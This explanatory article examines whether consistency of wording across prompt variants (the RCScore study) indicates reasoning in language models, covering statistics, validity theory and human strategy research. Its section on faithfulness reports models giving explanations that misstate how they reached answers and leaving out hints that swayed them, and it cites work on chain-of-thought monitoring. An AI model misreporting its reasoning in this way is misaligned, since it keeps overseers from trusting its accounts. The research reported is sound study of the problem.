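# Consistency of response style as a proxy for reasoning ability in language models

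## The claim and the terms it uses

Style consistency is how similarly a language model words its solutions to a problem when the wording of the prompt changes. A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a prompt is the text a user gives it. Researchers usually rate models by accuracy, the share of test questions they answer correctly. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model can also answer correctly by reproducing something close to the text it learned from. Researchers have therefore looked for further evidence in how models respond, and style consistency is one candidate.

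The case for this claim comes from *RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025), a study of how instructions affect models. The researchers gave ten openly available models mathematics and science problems, each with four differently phrased instructions, and scored how similar a model's responses to the same problem were in sentence structure, vocabulary and organisation. Across the 40 combinations of model and test, higher similarity went with higher accuracy (the correlation was 0.66 under one setting and 0.73 under another). They concluded that consistency is a useful proxy for accuracy, a proxy being a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure. Under future work, they go further and hypothesise that models with high consistency on complex problems are more likely to have "genuine, transferable reasoning skills" and less likely to rely on superficial pattern matching, which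 means producing a response because the prompt resembles familiar text, without working through the problem.

The score, also named RCScore, compares two responses and runs from 0 to 1. Four instructions yield four responses, which form six pairs, and the average score over those pairs is the Cross-Response Similarity, or CRS. The experiment included no separate measure of reasoning to compare with CRS. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that RCScore does not directly measure internal cognitive processes, and offer it as an indirect sign of how stable, and perhaps how deep, a model's approach is.

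Some models can now solve hard problems, including major open ones. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as the computer scientist Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, who use a proof-checking language, confirms that the proof is correct. How much anyone can learn about a particular model from the wording of its solutions remains an open question.

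### Same wording, same answer, same method

People call a model "consistent" in at least three senses, and a model can be consistent in one sense but not another, even in primary-school arithmetic. For example, a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many pencils does the teacher have now? The correct answer is 45. Suppose a model responds to one phrasing of the prompt with "Multiply 12 by 5 to get 60. Subtract 15 to get 45. The teacher has 45 pencils." The table compares this response with three invented responses to a second phrasing.

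| Response to the second phrasing | Wording | Final answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add 12 and 5 to get 17. Subtract 15 to get 2. The teacher has 2 pencils." | Nearly the same | Different | Different |
| "Fifteen pencils fill a box and a quarter. That leaves three and three-quarter boxes, which is 45." | Different | Same | Different |
| "Each of the five boxes brings a dozen, so sixty in all; once fifteen have gone, 55 remain." | Different | Different | Same, with a slip at the end |

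The first row shows only style consistency. The sentence frames stay the same while the calculation inside them goes wrong, and a measure of wording would still rate the two responses as similar. In the second row, only the answer stays the same. This is answer consistency, which measures how often the final answer repeats, whether or not it is right. A model that wrote "2 pencils" under every phrasing would score perfectly. A reader might think better of a model for finding both routes to 45, but the model would get a lower wording score for it.

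The third row is closest to the hypothesis, since the model understood what to do with the numbers but subtracted incorrectly. It is also the hardest to measure, because somebody has to judge whether two differently worded solutions make the same argument. Jang and colleagues measured style with a score that compares whole texts and gives the final answer no special weight. The score is also affected by the order of the material, so it picks up some of the method along with the wording. In practice the two overlap, because a model that follows the same steps will often use many of the same words.

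### Instruction, wording and meaning

A prompt for a test problem usually contains the problem and an instruction that tells the model what to do with it. An experimenter can change either.

Jang and colleagues kept each problem identical and changed only the instruction. They wrote it as a command ("Solve the problem step by step."), a question ("Could you solve the problem step by step?"), a statement that the problem should be solved that way, and an exclamation about how important it is to do so. They did not rewrite the problems because that would have taken more computing and might have accidentally changed their meaning. This small change to the instruction shifted accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points for one model on one test.

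A larger change is to paraphrase the question, which alters the words but keeps the meaning and therefore the correct answer: "A teacher bought five boxes, each with a dozen pencils, and has since handed out fifteen. How many does the teacher still have?" The answer is still 45, but the prompt no longer contains the original text, which a model might have memorised.

An altered problem keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. Replacing "gives away 15 pencils" with "borrows 15 pencils" makes the answer 75. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) built many everyday questions this way in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. In one, if the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, but if the soup is on the table, it gets colder. People and models both did well on the stove version and poorly on the table version, though the two differ by only one word.

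The right behaviour depends on which of these the experimenter has changed. A model should give the same answer as before when it gets a new instruction or a paraphrase. If the change alters the correct answer, a model that still answers 45 is consistent but wrong.

### Correlation

A correlation coefficient, written r, is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 the cases lie on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation at all. The usual version, Pearson's, is

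r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x and y are the two quantities, a bar marks an average and Σ means "add up over all cases". The top of the fraction grows when cases that are above average on one quantity are above average on the other too, and the bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose three models have consistency scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and accuracies of 50, 70 and 60 per cent. The top comes to 1, the bottom to 2, and r is 0.5. If the second and third models traded accuracies, r would be exactly 1. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, does the same calculation on rank order, so it registers any steady rise, straight or curved.

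In the example with r = 0.5, the most consistent model is not the most accurate one. A correlation describes a set of cases as a whole, and individual cases can depart from it. It also doesn't explain the pattern. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have larger feet and have had more lessons. Within a single class of seven-year-olds, shoe size would be close to useless for predicting reading ability, but someone who knew only the coefficient might not realize this.

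### Sampling and greedy decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one to add to the text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives "45" a probability of 0.9 and "55" a probability of 0.05 after the words "Subtract 15 to get", it will write the wrong number, "55", about once in twenty tries. Raising a setting called temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn, and lowering it makes them less likely. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response every time. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) points out that, without sampling, a model prompted with "The cat" ends up with the same text as one prompted with "The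 cat sat", provided that "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat".

Jang and colleagues ran every model under two decoding settings, greedy decoding and what they label beam search (a technique that keeps several candidate texts going at once). The second setting used a temperature of 1.0 and restricted the choice to the likelier tokens, so its output was partly random. Under greedy decoding, any difference between two responses should come from the difference between the prompts. Under the second setting, a model can word its solution differently even when the prompt is unchanged, so a low consistency score reflects both this random variation and the effect of the instruction.

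### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats, and validity is the degree to which it reflects what people say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, because it gives the same figure each time the same person steps on it, but that figure is always wrong. This is a mild failure of validity, because the scale still ranks people correctly by weight and anyone can subtract the error. Using shoe size to measure reading ability is a worse failure, because shoe size can be measured consistently but there is no fixed error to subtract that would turn it into a reading score.

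Both ideas apply twice over here. They apply to a model's answers, which can repeat without being right, and people give such answers too. Studdiford and Lupyan put some of their questions to 70 people a second time and found a correlation of 0.60 between the first and second results. By their estimate, missing a question once made a second miss 3.84 times as likely, so the errors were mostly not lapses of attention. And they apply to CRS itself. A researcher who repeated the measurement and got the same scores would have shown that CRS is reliable. To show that it is a valid measure of reasoning would take some independent evidence of which models reason. (Jang and colleagues also use the word "reliability", but in the everyday sense of a model that one can depend on.)

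### What counts as reasoning

Jang and colleagues do not define genuine reasoning. A workable definition, close to what their word "transferable" implies, is that a model reasons when its steps depend on the structure of the problem and therefore carry over to unfamiliar problems. The pencil problem's structure is a number of equal groups, less some items removed. A model that works from this structure can also handle 7 crates of 24 bottles with 31 broken, even if it has never seen a question about bottles, while a model that matches patterns may solve the pencil problem but fail on the crates. The definition does not require consciousness, and experimenters can test whether a model meets it by changing the problems.

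Researchers contest the definition of reasoning on several grounds. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, in which reasoning is a search where each step depends on the result of the one before and the solver decides when to stop based on what it has found so far. The paper distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, the near-exact recall of a text, and from what it calls comprehension, a learned association strong enough to complete a pattern even when someone paraphrases the question. These distinctions complicate the style-consistency hypothesis, because they imply that a model can respond consistently to reworded questions without reasoning.

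Højer doubts that the word "reasoning" applies to language models. On this account, a model is a function from text to probabilities for the next token, and what looks like logic is regularity absorbed from the training data. Højer offers a way to measure whether those probabilities hold steady when a text is reworded without changing its logic, but adds that the result would show only how stable the function is. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly argues that occasionally outperforming people on reasoning tasks does not prove genuine reasoning. By contrast, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model which writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself is doing a form of reasoning, even though it learned to do so by imitation and the process is brittle and lacks common sense.

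Studdiford and Lupyan dispute the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching. They tested 142 people and 46 models, and found that irrelevant content misled the people as easily as it misled many of the models. When told that the coffee is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of participants correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the question mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent said that the stew gets colder. The two questions have the same structure, so a strict reading of the working definition would imply that people do not reason about such everyday situations. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that conclusion and infer that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. This is a good reason to treat reasoning in the working sense as a matter of degree, which a solver can show on some problems and lack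 on others. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-evaluates one well-known set of varied arithmetic problems, is similarly cautious and challenges firm verdicts in either direction.

The word "unfamiliar" is also hard to apply in practice, because what is familiar to a model depends on its training data. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of school arithmetic questions. A model that has seen three may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may complete the next one by repeating a learned pattern, and the two solutions could read exactly alike.

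## The argument for the proxy and the rival explanations

Jang and colleagues sketch an argument for treating consistent wording as a sign of reasoning, but they do not set it out in steps. In full, it has three premises:

1. A solver that can reason about a problem has a stable method for it.
2. A stable method produces stable text.
3. A solver that only matches patterns depends on the wording of the prompt, so new wording changes what it writes.

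If all three are true, a model whose solutions read alike across different wordings of a problem is more likely to be reasoning. Jang and colleagues come closest to stating this when they suggest that robust problem-solving ability "may manifest as more stable expressive patterns".

The argument works best as a claim about probability. It doesn't need every reasoning model to be consistent, only that consistency is more common among models that reason than among models that match patterns. Suppose that half of all models reason, that 70 per cent of those word their solutions consistently, and that 35 per cent of the pattern matchers do too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a consistent model reasons is

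(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 0.67

so finding that a model is consistent raises the chance from one in two to two in three. If the two percentages were equal, consistency would carry no information, and if pattern matchers were the more consistent group, it would count against reasoning. The premises about methods and text are reasons to think that the 70 is high. The premise about pattern matching is a reason to think that the 35 is low.

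Some of the study's results fit this picture. Larger models were generally more accurate and more consistent than smaller ones from the same developer. With partly random decoding, Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 23.3 per cent on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, and had a consistency score of 0.44. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 5.0 per cent and had a consistency score of 0.31.

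Jang and colleagues also strengthen their hypothesis by limiting it to complex problems. A one-line sum leaves little room for variety, so almost any model will word the solution the same way twice. The solution to a competition problem could be written differently at many points, and a model without a settled approach would be unlikely to write it the same way at all of them under four different instructions.

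The experiment gives the least support to the premise about pattern matching. All four prompts contained the same problem and varied only the instruction, so a model that had memorised the solution would have had little trouble recalling it. The instruction did affect accuracy, but the largest shift was only five of the AIME's 30 problems, under partly random decoding. Under greedy decoding, the largest shift in the study's tables was three problems.

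### Skilled people often vary their methods

Psychologists have studied whether people who are good at solving problems stick to one method. *Computational estimation strategies of professional mathematicians* (1992) describes 44 academic mathematicians who estimated the answers to 20 multiplication and division problems and explained their methods. They were accurate, and they used as many as 23 different strategies for a single problem. Eighteen of them took the test again several months later and used a different strategy on 9 to 17 of the 20 problems. A consistency score based on their two sets of explanations would probably have been low.

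Dowker, Flood and colleagues also found that variety and skill went together when they compared mathematicians, accountants, psychology students and English students in *Estimation strategies of four groups*. The mathematicians were the most accurate and the English students the least. The mathematicians and accountants used more appropriate strategies than the students.

The psychologist Robert Siegler explains such findings with overlapping waves theory, which holds that a person knows several ways of solving a problem at any given time, and that learning changes how often they use each one. *Strategy Use and Strategy Choice in Fraction Magnitude Comparison* (Fazio, DeWolf and Siegler, 2016) notes that the same person may solve the same problem in different ways within a single session. Children can switch methods on the same problem within minutes, according to Siegler and Campbell's *Diagnosing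 individual differences in strategy choice procedures*. Variety may even help people learn. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports that children who come up with several strategies, including wrong ones, frequently learn more than children who come up with only one or two correct ones.

These findings count against the argument, although some of the variety is compatible with it. Fazio and colleagues asked college students to pick the larger of two fractions on 48 problems and recorded the method they used for each. Students at a selective university got 96 per cent right and used about 11 methods each. At a community college, the stronger students used about 12 methods and got 93 per cent right, while the weaker ones used 8 and got 52 per cent right.

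Much of the variety among the strong students came from fitting the method to the problem. When the two fractions had the same denominator, the university students compared the numerators 95 per cent of the time. When one fraction was above a half and the other below, they usually gave that as their whole explanation. A solver like this uses many methods overall but a fairly predictable one for each kind of problem, and CRS compares only responses to the same problem. The retested mathematicians are a harder case for the argument, because they changed their methods on identical problems.

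When a standard procedure exists, accurate solvers may use little else. The usual way to solve 3(x + 1) = 15 is to multiply out the bracket, although dividing both sides by 3 is quicker. In *Exploring students' procedural flexibility in three countries*, Star, Tuomela and colleagues (2022) gave 791 school students in Spain, Finland and Sweden twelve equations and asked them to solve each in more than one way. They counted a student as flexible on an equation if the student knew several methods and could pick the most suitable.

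Flexibility and accuracy correlated at 0.60 overall. Yet the most accurate group, Spanish high-school students on the advanced track, relied heavily on the standard method. They solved an average of 8.7 of the 12 equations, compared with 7.9 for Finnish students on the same track and 7.5 for Swedish ones. Only 2 per cent of the Spanish students both knew the standard method and chose a better-suited one at the first attempt on any equation, against 38 per cent in Finland and 58 per cent in Sweden. Star and colleagues note that Spanish teaching emphasises routine practice, so these students' consistent use of one method seems to reflect training as well as ability.

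Experts can depart from the standard method, but they sometimes keep to it. *The nature and development of experts' strategy flexibility for solving equations* (Star and Newton, 2009) reports interviews with eight experts, who knew several ways to solve equations but did not consistently choose the most efficient. In teaching experiments by Rittle-Johnson and Star, summarised by Star and colleagues, students who compared different solutions to the same equation generally became more flexible and more accurate. This is some causal evidence that stable methods are not the mark of ability, because if they were, teaching students to vary their methods should not have helped.

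In *A Complicated Relationship*, Garcia Coppersmith and Star (2022) had American high-school students solve five problems and then solve them again by a different method. On the first attempt, students were right 85 per cent of the time with the standard method and 70 per cent with a method the researchers rated as better. But students who switched between these two types of method got both answers right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for those who used the standard method twice. Some students who repeated a method probably knew no other, and the researchers excluded cases where a student used a poor method. Even so, repeating a method was not the best sign that a student understood the problem.

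### Stable answers can be stably wrong

A study of logic puzzles separates stability from correctness more clearly. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026) reanalysed the answers of 100 people who had attempted 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart. A syllogism gives two statements, such as "All architects are bakers" and "All chemists are bakers", and asks what follows. Nothing follows from these two, but in earlier studies 47 per cent of participants concluded that all architects are chemists.

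Bombach and colleagues described each syllogism by six yes-or-no features, such as whether a statement is about "all" or "some". Every syllogism therefore has six neighbours that differ from it in one feature. They measured how much a person's response to a syllogism x differed from the same person's responses to its neighbours:

V(x) = √[ (1/6) Σ d(f(x), f(y))² ]

where f(x) is the response to x, the sum runs over the six neighbours y, and d counts the features on which two responses differ. A person who gives the same response throughout has a variability of zero.

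The researchers then sorted the participants into three groups by their typical responses and their variability, without using correctness.

| Group | Correct answers | Average variability |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 67.2% | 0.307 |
| Middle | 37.9% | 0.471 |
| Least accurate | 30.3% | 0.389 |

The most accurate people varied the least, which fits the argument for the proxy, but the least accurate people varied less than the middle group. Stability can be misleading. "No valid conclusion" is the right answer to 37 of the 64 syllogisms, so a person who gave that answer every time without reading the questions would have a variability of zero and score 58 per cent, well above two of the three groups.

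When an answer had been out of line with a person's answers to neighbouring problems, they were less likely to repeat it on the second test if it was correct and more likely to correct it if it was wrong. Right and wrong answers were therefore both more likely to persist when they fitted the person's usual pattern. Participants' response patterns were also closer to their own from the week before than to other people's, so part of the stability was personal habit.

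This evidence is a limited guide to language models. Neighbouring syllogisms are different problems, often with different correct answers, so even a perfect reasoner would vary somewhat. The mathematicians had months between their two tests, while a model starts afresh with each prompt and, under greedy decoding, has no random variation. Training may also have left a model with one favoured method where a person has several. The human studies do show that ability doesn't generally produce a stable method. How stable a person's method is depends heavily on whether the task has a standard procedure and how much they have practised it.

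### From the method to the text

Inferring a model's method from the style of its text works only if the written solution reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful.

A model's account of its reasoning does not always match how it reached the answer, even in simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model's internal workings from components they could interpret, mapped how the components influenced each other, and checked the map by suppressing some of them in the model itself. They found two parallel processes that together gave 95. One estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in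 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The model had presumably learned that explanation from the many texts that contain it, and would probably give much the same one however the question was phrased. It would then get a high consistency score, which would reflect how textbooks explain addition. However, the model answered without written working and gave its explanation only afterwards.

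Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on the harder of two sets of questions, which is a difficulty for a hypothesis about complex problems.

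Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failing without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and supported each answer with a plausible argument. The rate of such contradictory pairs was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The problem varies widely between models, and a reader can't tell from one well-argued response whether the model that wrote it is prone to the problem.

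Written solutions still have some value as evidence despite these results. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text that the model needs to compute it. A model that cannot solve a problem internally has to write down intermediate results and use them. Many AIME problems are probably of this kind for the models that Jang and colleagues tested. For those problems, the steps in a correct solution are decent evidence of how the model reached the answer. The vocabulary and sentence structure are much weaker evidence, because the same calculation would work as well in other words.

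### Four rival explanations

Even if consistent models tend to be more accurate, ability may not be the cause of their consistency. There are at least four other explanations, and more than one may be true.

One rival explanation is that the problem is easy or familiar. Models answer easy questions correctly, and easy questions also have short, conventional solutions that leave little room for variety. In the study, Gemma 3-27B had a consistency score of 0.51 on the AIME and 0.74 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, under greedy decoding. Its accuracy was 27.5 per cent on the AIME and 94.4 per cent on GSM8K. Because the model was the same, its general ability can't account for the difference. A problem that appeared many times in the training data could have the same effect even if it is hard for people.

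A model may also reuse a memorised template, filling in new details without checking that the template fits. Researchers have found models reusing familiar solutions on altered problems. An example that Jang and colleagues use to show high similarity unintentionally illustrates how a template can produce it. They compare a paragraph about analysing algorithms with one about evaluating mathematical proofs, written in the same sentence frames. The pair scores 0.64. Under greedy decoding, only three of the 40 combinations of model and test had a higher average. On a test where the template usually fits, a model that relies on it would be both consistent and accurate.

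Another possible explanation for consistency is a house style learned in post-training, when a developer trains a text-predicting model further to be a helpful assistant. There is evidence that post-training can make a model's writing more uniform. A model might then open every solution in the same way and lay out its steps under the same headings, whether or not the solution is right. Google's small Gemma 3-4B averaged 0.53 for consistency over the four tests under greedy decoding, slightly above the 0.51 of Alibaba's far larger Qwen 2.5-72B, even though the Qwen model was more accurate on all four. A difference in house style would explain this more easily than a difference in ability, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

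Finally, greedy decoding can raise consistency by removing variety, without adding to the model's knowledge. This cannot explain the whole correlation, because Jang and colleagues also found it when every model used greedy decoding. Still, consistency scores from different decoding settings are not comparable.

The explanations make different predictions, so other kinds of evidence can help to tell them apart. The table compares them.

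| Explanation | Different models on one test | Reworded questions | One model's individual answers | Altered problems | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability causes stability | More accurate models are more consistent | Correct answers stay correct | Consistent wording goes with correct answers, even at equal difficulty | Consistent models adapt to the change | Better reasoning brings more consistency |
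| The problem is easy or familiar | Little correlation, unless some models have seen the test | Answers hold while the problem remains recognisable | Consistent wording goes with correct answers only because it marks easier problems | Accuracy falls as problems become less familiar | Practice raises consistency on the practised type |
| The model reuses a template | Correlation depends on how often the template fits | Answers hold if the new wording still triggers the template | Consistent wording can accompany a repeated error | The old solution returns | Drilling set solutions raises consistency |
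| Post-training gave a house style | Consistency follows the developer more than accuracy | Wording holds even where answers change | Wording reveals little about correctness | Wording holds whether or not the model adapts | Style training raises consistency but not accuracy |
| Decoding removes variety | No correlation when all models use the same rule | Greedy decoding steadies right and wrong answers alike | Repeating an identical prompt produces much of the variation | No particular effect | Consistency changes without any training |

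Several predictions overlap. For example, ability and familiarity both predict that consistently worded answers are more often right, so a researcher has to compare problems of equal difficulty to tell the two explanations apart. Altered problems are better for separating ability from templates, because a template that produced the right answer to the original problem will often produce the wrong answer to the new version.

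### What a valid proxy needs

A correlation is only a starting point for a proxy, and psychologists and medical statisticians have proposed stricter conditions.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer is a valid test of temperature because heat makes its liquid expand. Shoe size is not a valid test of reading ability because reading better doesn't affect foot size. For consistency to be a valid test of reasoning ability, that ability would have to be a real property of models and would have to make their wording more stable. Jang and colleagues' experiment compares consistency with accuracy, so it doesn't test either requirement.

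This standard may be too strict for some purposes. Someone who only wants to guess which of two models is more accurate can use any reliable correlate without knowing why the correlation exists, because they can check the guesses against actual accuracy. But reasoning has no agreed measure to check against, so justifying a proxy for it depends much more on knowing why the correlation exists.

A score should also not track things it is not supposed to measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and tabulating all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method. Otherwise, the method itself may be producing the agreement.

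A researcher could measure a language model's reasoning by consistency and by performance on altered problems, and its tidiness of layout by consistency and by human ratings. If the two consistency scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with the other measure of the same trait, the proposed measure of reasoning would mostly reflect style. The three parts of RCScore cannot replace this test, since they all compare the same pairs of texts, but they do offer a hint. Under greedy decoding, similarity of vocabulary had the highest correlation with accuracy, at 0.79, and similarity of organisation the lowest, at 0.66. If a stable method explained the correlation, organisation might have been expected to correlate more strongly, since it is the part closest to the order of the steps. With 40 cases, the difference may not mean much.

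Medicine has a further condition, because doctors act on proxies as well as reading them. A drug trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as cholesterol, which they call a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when this is safe. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. In symbols,

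P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should not change their prediction.

The drug torcetrapib shows that improving a proxy can fail to improve the outcome it correlates with. People with more HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, have less heart disease, and torcetrapib raises HDL. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) tested it on about 15,000 patients in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*. After a year the drug had raised HDL by 72 per cent, but 93 of the patients taking it died, compared with 59 in the similarly sized comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which HDL does not measure.

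Jang and colleagues' two decoding settings allow a rough version of this test, with accuracy as the outcome. Switching from partly random to greedy decoding raised consistency in all 40 combinations of model and test. By the averages in their tables, accuracy rose in 25 of them and fell in 14, often by very little. The most striking case is Gemma 3-12B on the AIME. Its consistency rose from 0.36 to 0.57, the highest of the ten models, while its accuracy fell from 22.5 per cent to 3.3 per cent, the lowest of the ten. A fall that large suggests that something specific went wrong with the model's greedy responses, so this case shouldn't count for too much. A defender of the proxy could reply that consistency is meant for comparing models under the same setting. That restriction is reasonable, but it means a developer could not treat a rise in consistency as proof of improvement without checking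 what caused it.

Lastly, a proxy should provide information that researchers don't already have. If they have the correct answers to a test, they can measure accuracy directly, so consistency has to tell them something beyond accuracy. If they don't have the answers, consistency might help them estimate accuracy, which would be useful but more modest.

Partial correlation is one way to check for extra information. It measures how closely two quantities are related after allowing for a third. With C for consistency, A for accuracy and R for some separate test of reasoning, such as a set of altered problems, it is

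r(C,R | A) = [r(C,R) − r(C,A) × r(A,R)] / √{[1 − r(C,A)²] × [1 − r(A,R)²]}

Consistency and accuracy correlate at 0.73 under greedy decoding. If accuracy correlated at 0.80 with the separate test, and consistency contributed nothing beyond accuracy, consistency would still correlate with that test at about 0.58 (0.73 × 0.80), but the partial correlation controlling for accuracy would be zero. A raw correlation of 0.70 would leave a partial correlation of about 0.28, which would be some evidence for the hypothesis. A researcher who reported only the raw correlation of 0.58 could easily mistake it for strong support.

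## How similarity between responses is scored

Consistent wording can be evidence of reasoning only if the similarity score depends on how a model solves a problem as well as on the phrases it uses. RCScore's formulas and published examples show what affects its score and what does not.

### The four instructions

Jang and colleagues took their four instruction styles from a standard classification of English clauses. Each prompt contains the problem in its original wording, followed by an instruction in one of the styles.

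| Style | First sentence of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Declarative | "The problem should be solved step by step." |
| Interrogative | "Could you solve the problem step by step?" |
| Exclamative | "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!" |
| Imperative | "Solve the problem step by step." |

A second sentence in the same style asks for the answer in a set format. Every prompt then ends with the same two lines, labelled "Solution" and "Answer". The researchers also kept the main verbs the same and gave the four instructions about equally varied vocabulary.

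Because only the instruction changes, CRS measures how a model reacts to a small change near the end of the prompt. A model could score highly and still word its solution quite differently if someone paraphrased the problem itself.

### Sentence structure

The first part of RCScore, Structurality, measures how similar two responses are in grammar. The software first pairs sentences that are close in meaning, as measured by BERTScore. BERTScore represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, matches it to the word in the other text with the most similar numbers, and averages how close the matches are.

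A parser then labels each word with its part of speech and its grammatical link to the word it depends on. In "Tom buys eggs", "Tom" is a proper noun acting as the subject of a verb, and "eggs" is a noun acting as the object of a verb. Each of these descriptions is one pattern. The Jaccard index compares the patterns in two paired sentences by dividing the number they share by the number found in either:

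J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Anna sells bread" has the same two patterns as "Tom buys eggs", so the index is 1. "Anna sells fresh bread" adds a third pattern, an adjective modifying a noun, so the index falls to 2/3. (These counts leave out the main verb, which depends on no other word.) Structurality is the average over all the paired sentences:

Structurality = (1/|M|) × Σ J(P(s), P(t))

where M is the set of sentence pairs (s, t) and P(s) is the set of patterns in sentence s.

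Two phrases can have the same grammar while sharing almost no words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), which looks for repeated sequences of parts of speech, gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". Replacing one number with another normally leaves the grammar unchanged, so Structurality will usually miss an arithmetic error.

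### Vocabulary

Lexicality, the second part, is the average of two measures of shared wording:

Lexicality = 0.5 × S_TF + 0.5 × S_RL

S_TF is the cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors. Each response becomes a list of numbers with one entry per word. The entry increases with how often the word appears in that response and how rare it is in other texts. The cosine is 1 when two responses use the same words in the same proportions, in any order, and 0 when they have no words in common.

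S_RL is ROUGE-L, which does depend on order. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced it for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts of m and n words,

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

if the shares of the two texts that the subsequence covers count equally.

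Suppose a problem asks how many eggs a man gets if he buys three packs of four, and a model answers "He buys 3 packs of 4, so 12 eggs". This response is nine words long, counting each number as a word. The table compares it with two other responses.

| Other response | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He buys 3 packs of 4, so 7 eggs" | 8 words | 2 × 8 / (9 + 9) = 8/9, about 0.89 | No |
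| "Four eggs three times over makes a dozen" | 1 word ("eggs") | 2 × 1 / (9 + 8), about 0.12 | Yes |

The wrong answer scores more than seven times as high as the right one. The TF-IDF half of Lexicality has the same problem. If every word has equal weight, the cosines are also about 0.89 and 0.12. Realistic weights would change these values somewhat, but "12" and "dozen" would still count as different words. A wrong number lowers the score even less in a longer solution. Two 200-word responses that differ only in the final number have a ROUGE-L of 0.995.

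### Organisation

To compute the third part, Coherence, the software divides each response into chunks, matches chunks that are similar in meaning and vocabulary, and calculates four quantities:

- **Order (O)** is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau: the number of pairs of chunks that come in the same order in both responses, minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs.
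- **Position (P)** measures whether matched chunks come at similar points in the two responses, with extra weight on the beginning and end.
- **Continuity (N)** measures whether matched chunks follow one another in sequence in both responses.
- **Semantic match (C)** measures how close matched chunks are in meaning.

The formula averages the four and multiplies the result by a content penalty, C²:

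Coherence = (0.25 × O + 0.25 × P + 0.25 × N + 0.25 × C) × C²

If two responses have four chunks each and the last two are swapped, five of the six pairs keep their order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and O is 0.83. The penalty is meant to stop unrelated texts from scoring well just because their chunks happen to line up. With perfect order, position and continuity, a semantic match of 0.9 gives a Coherence of 0.79, while a match of 0.5 gives 0.22.

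### From one pair to a model's score

RCScore is the average of Structurality, Lexicality and Coherence. For each problem, CRS averages it over the six pairs that four responses can form:

CRS = (1/6) × Σ RCScore(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

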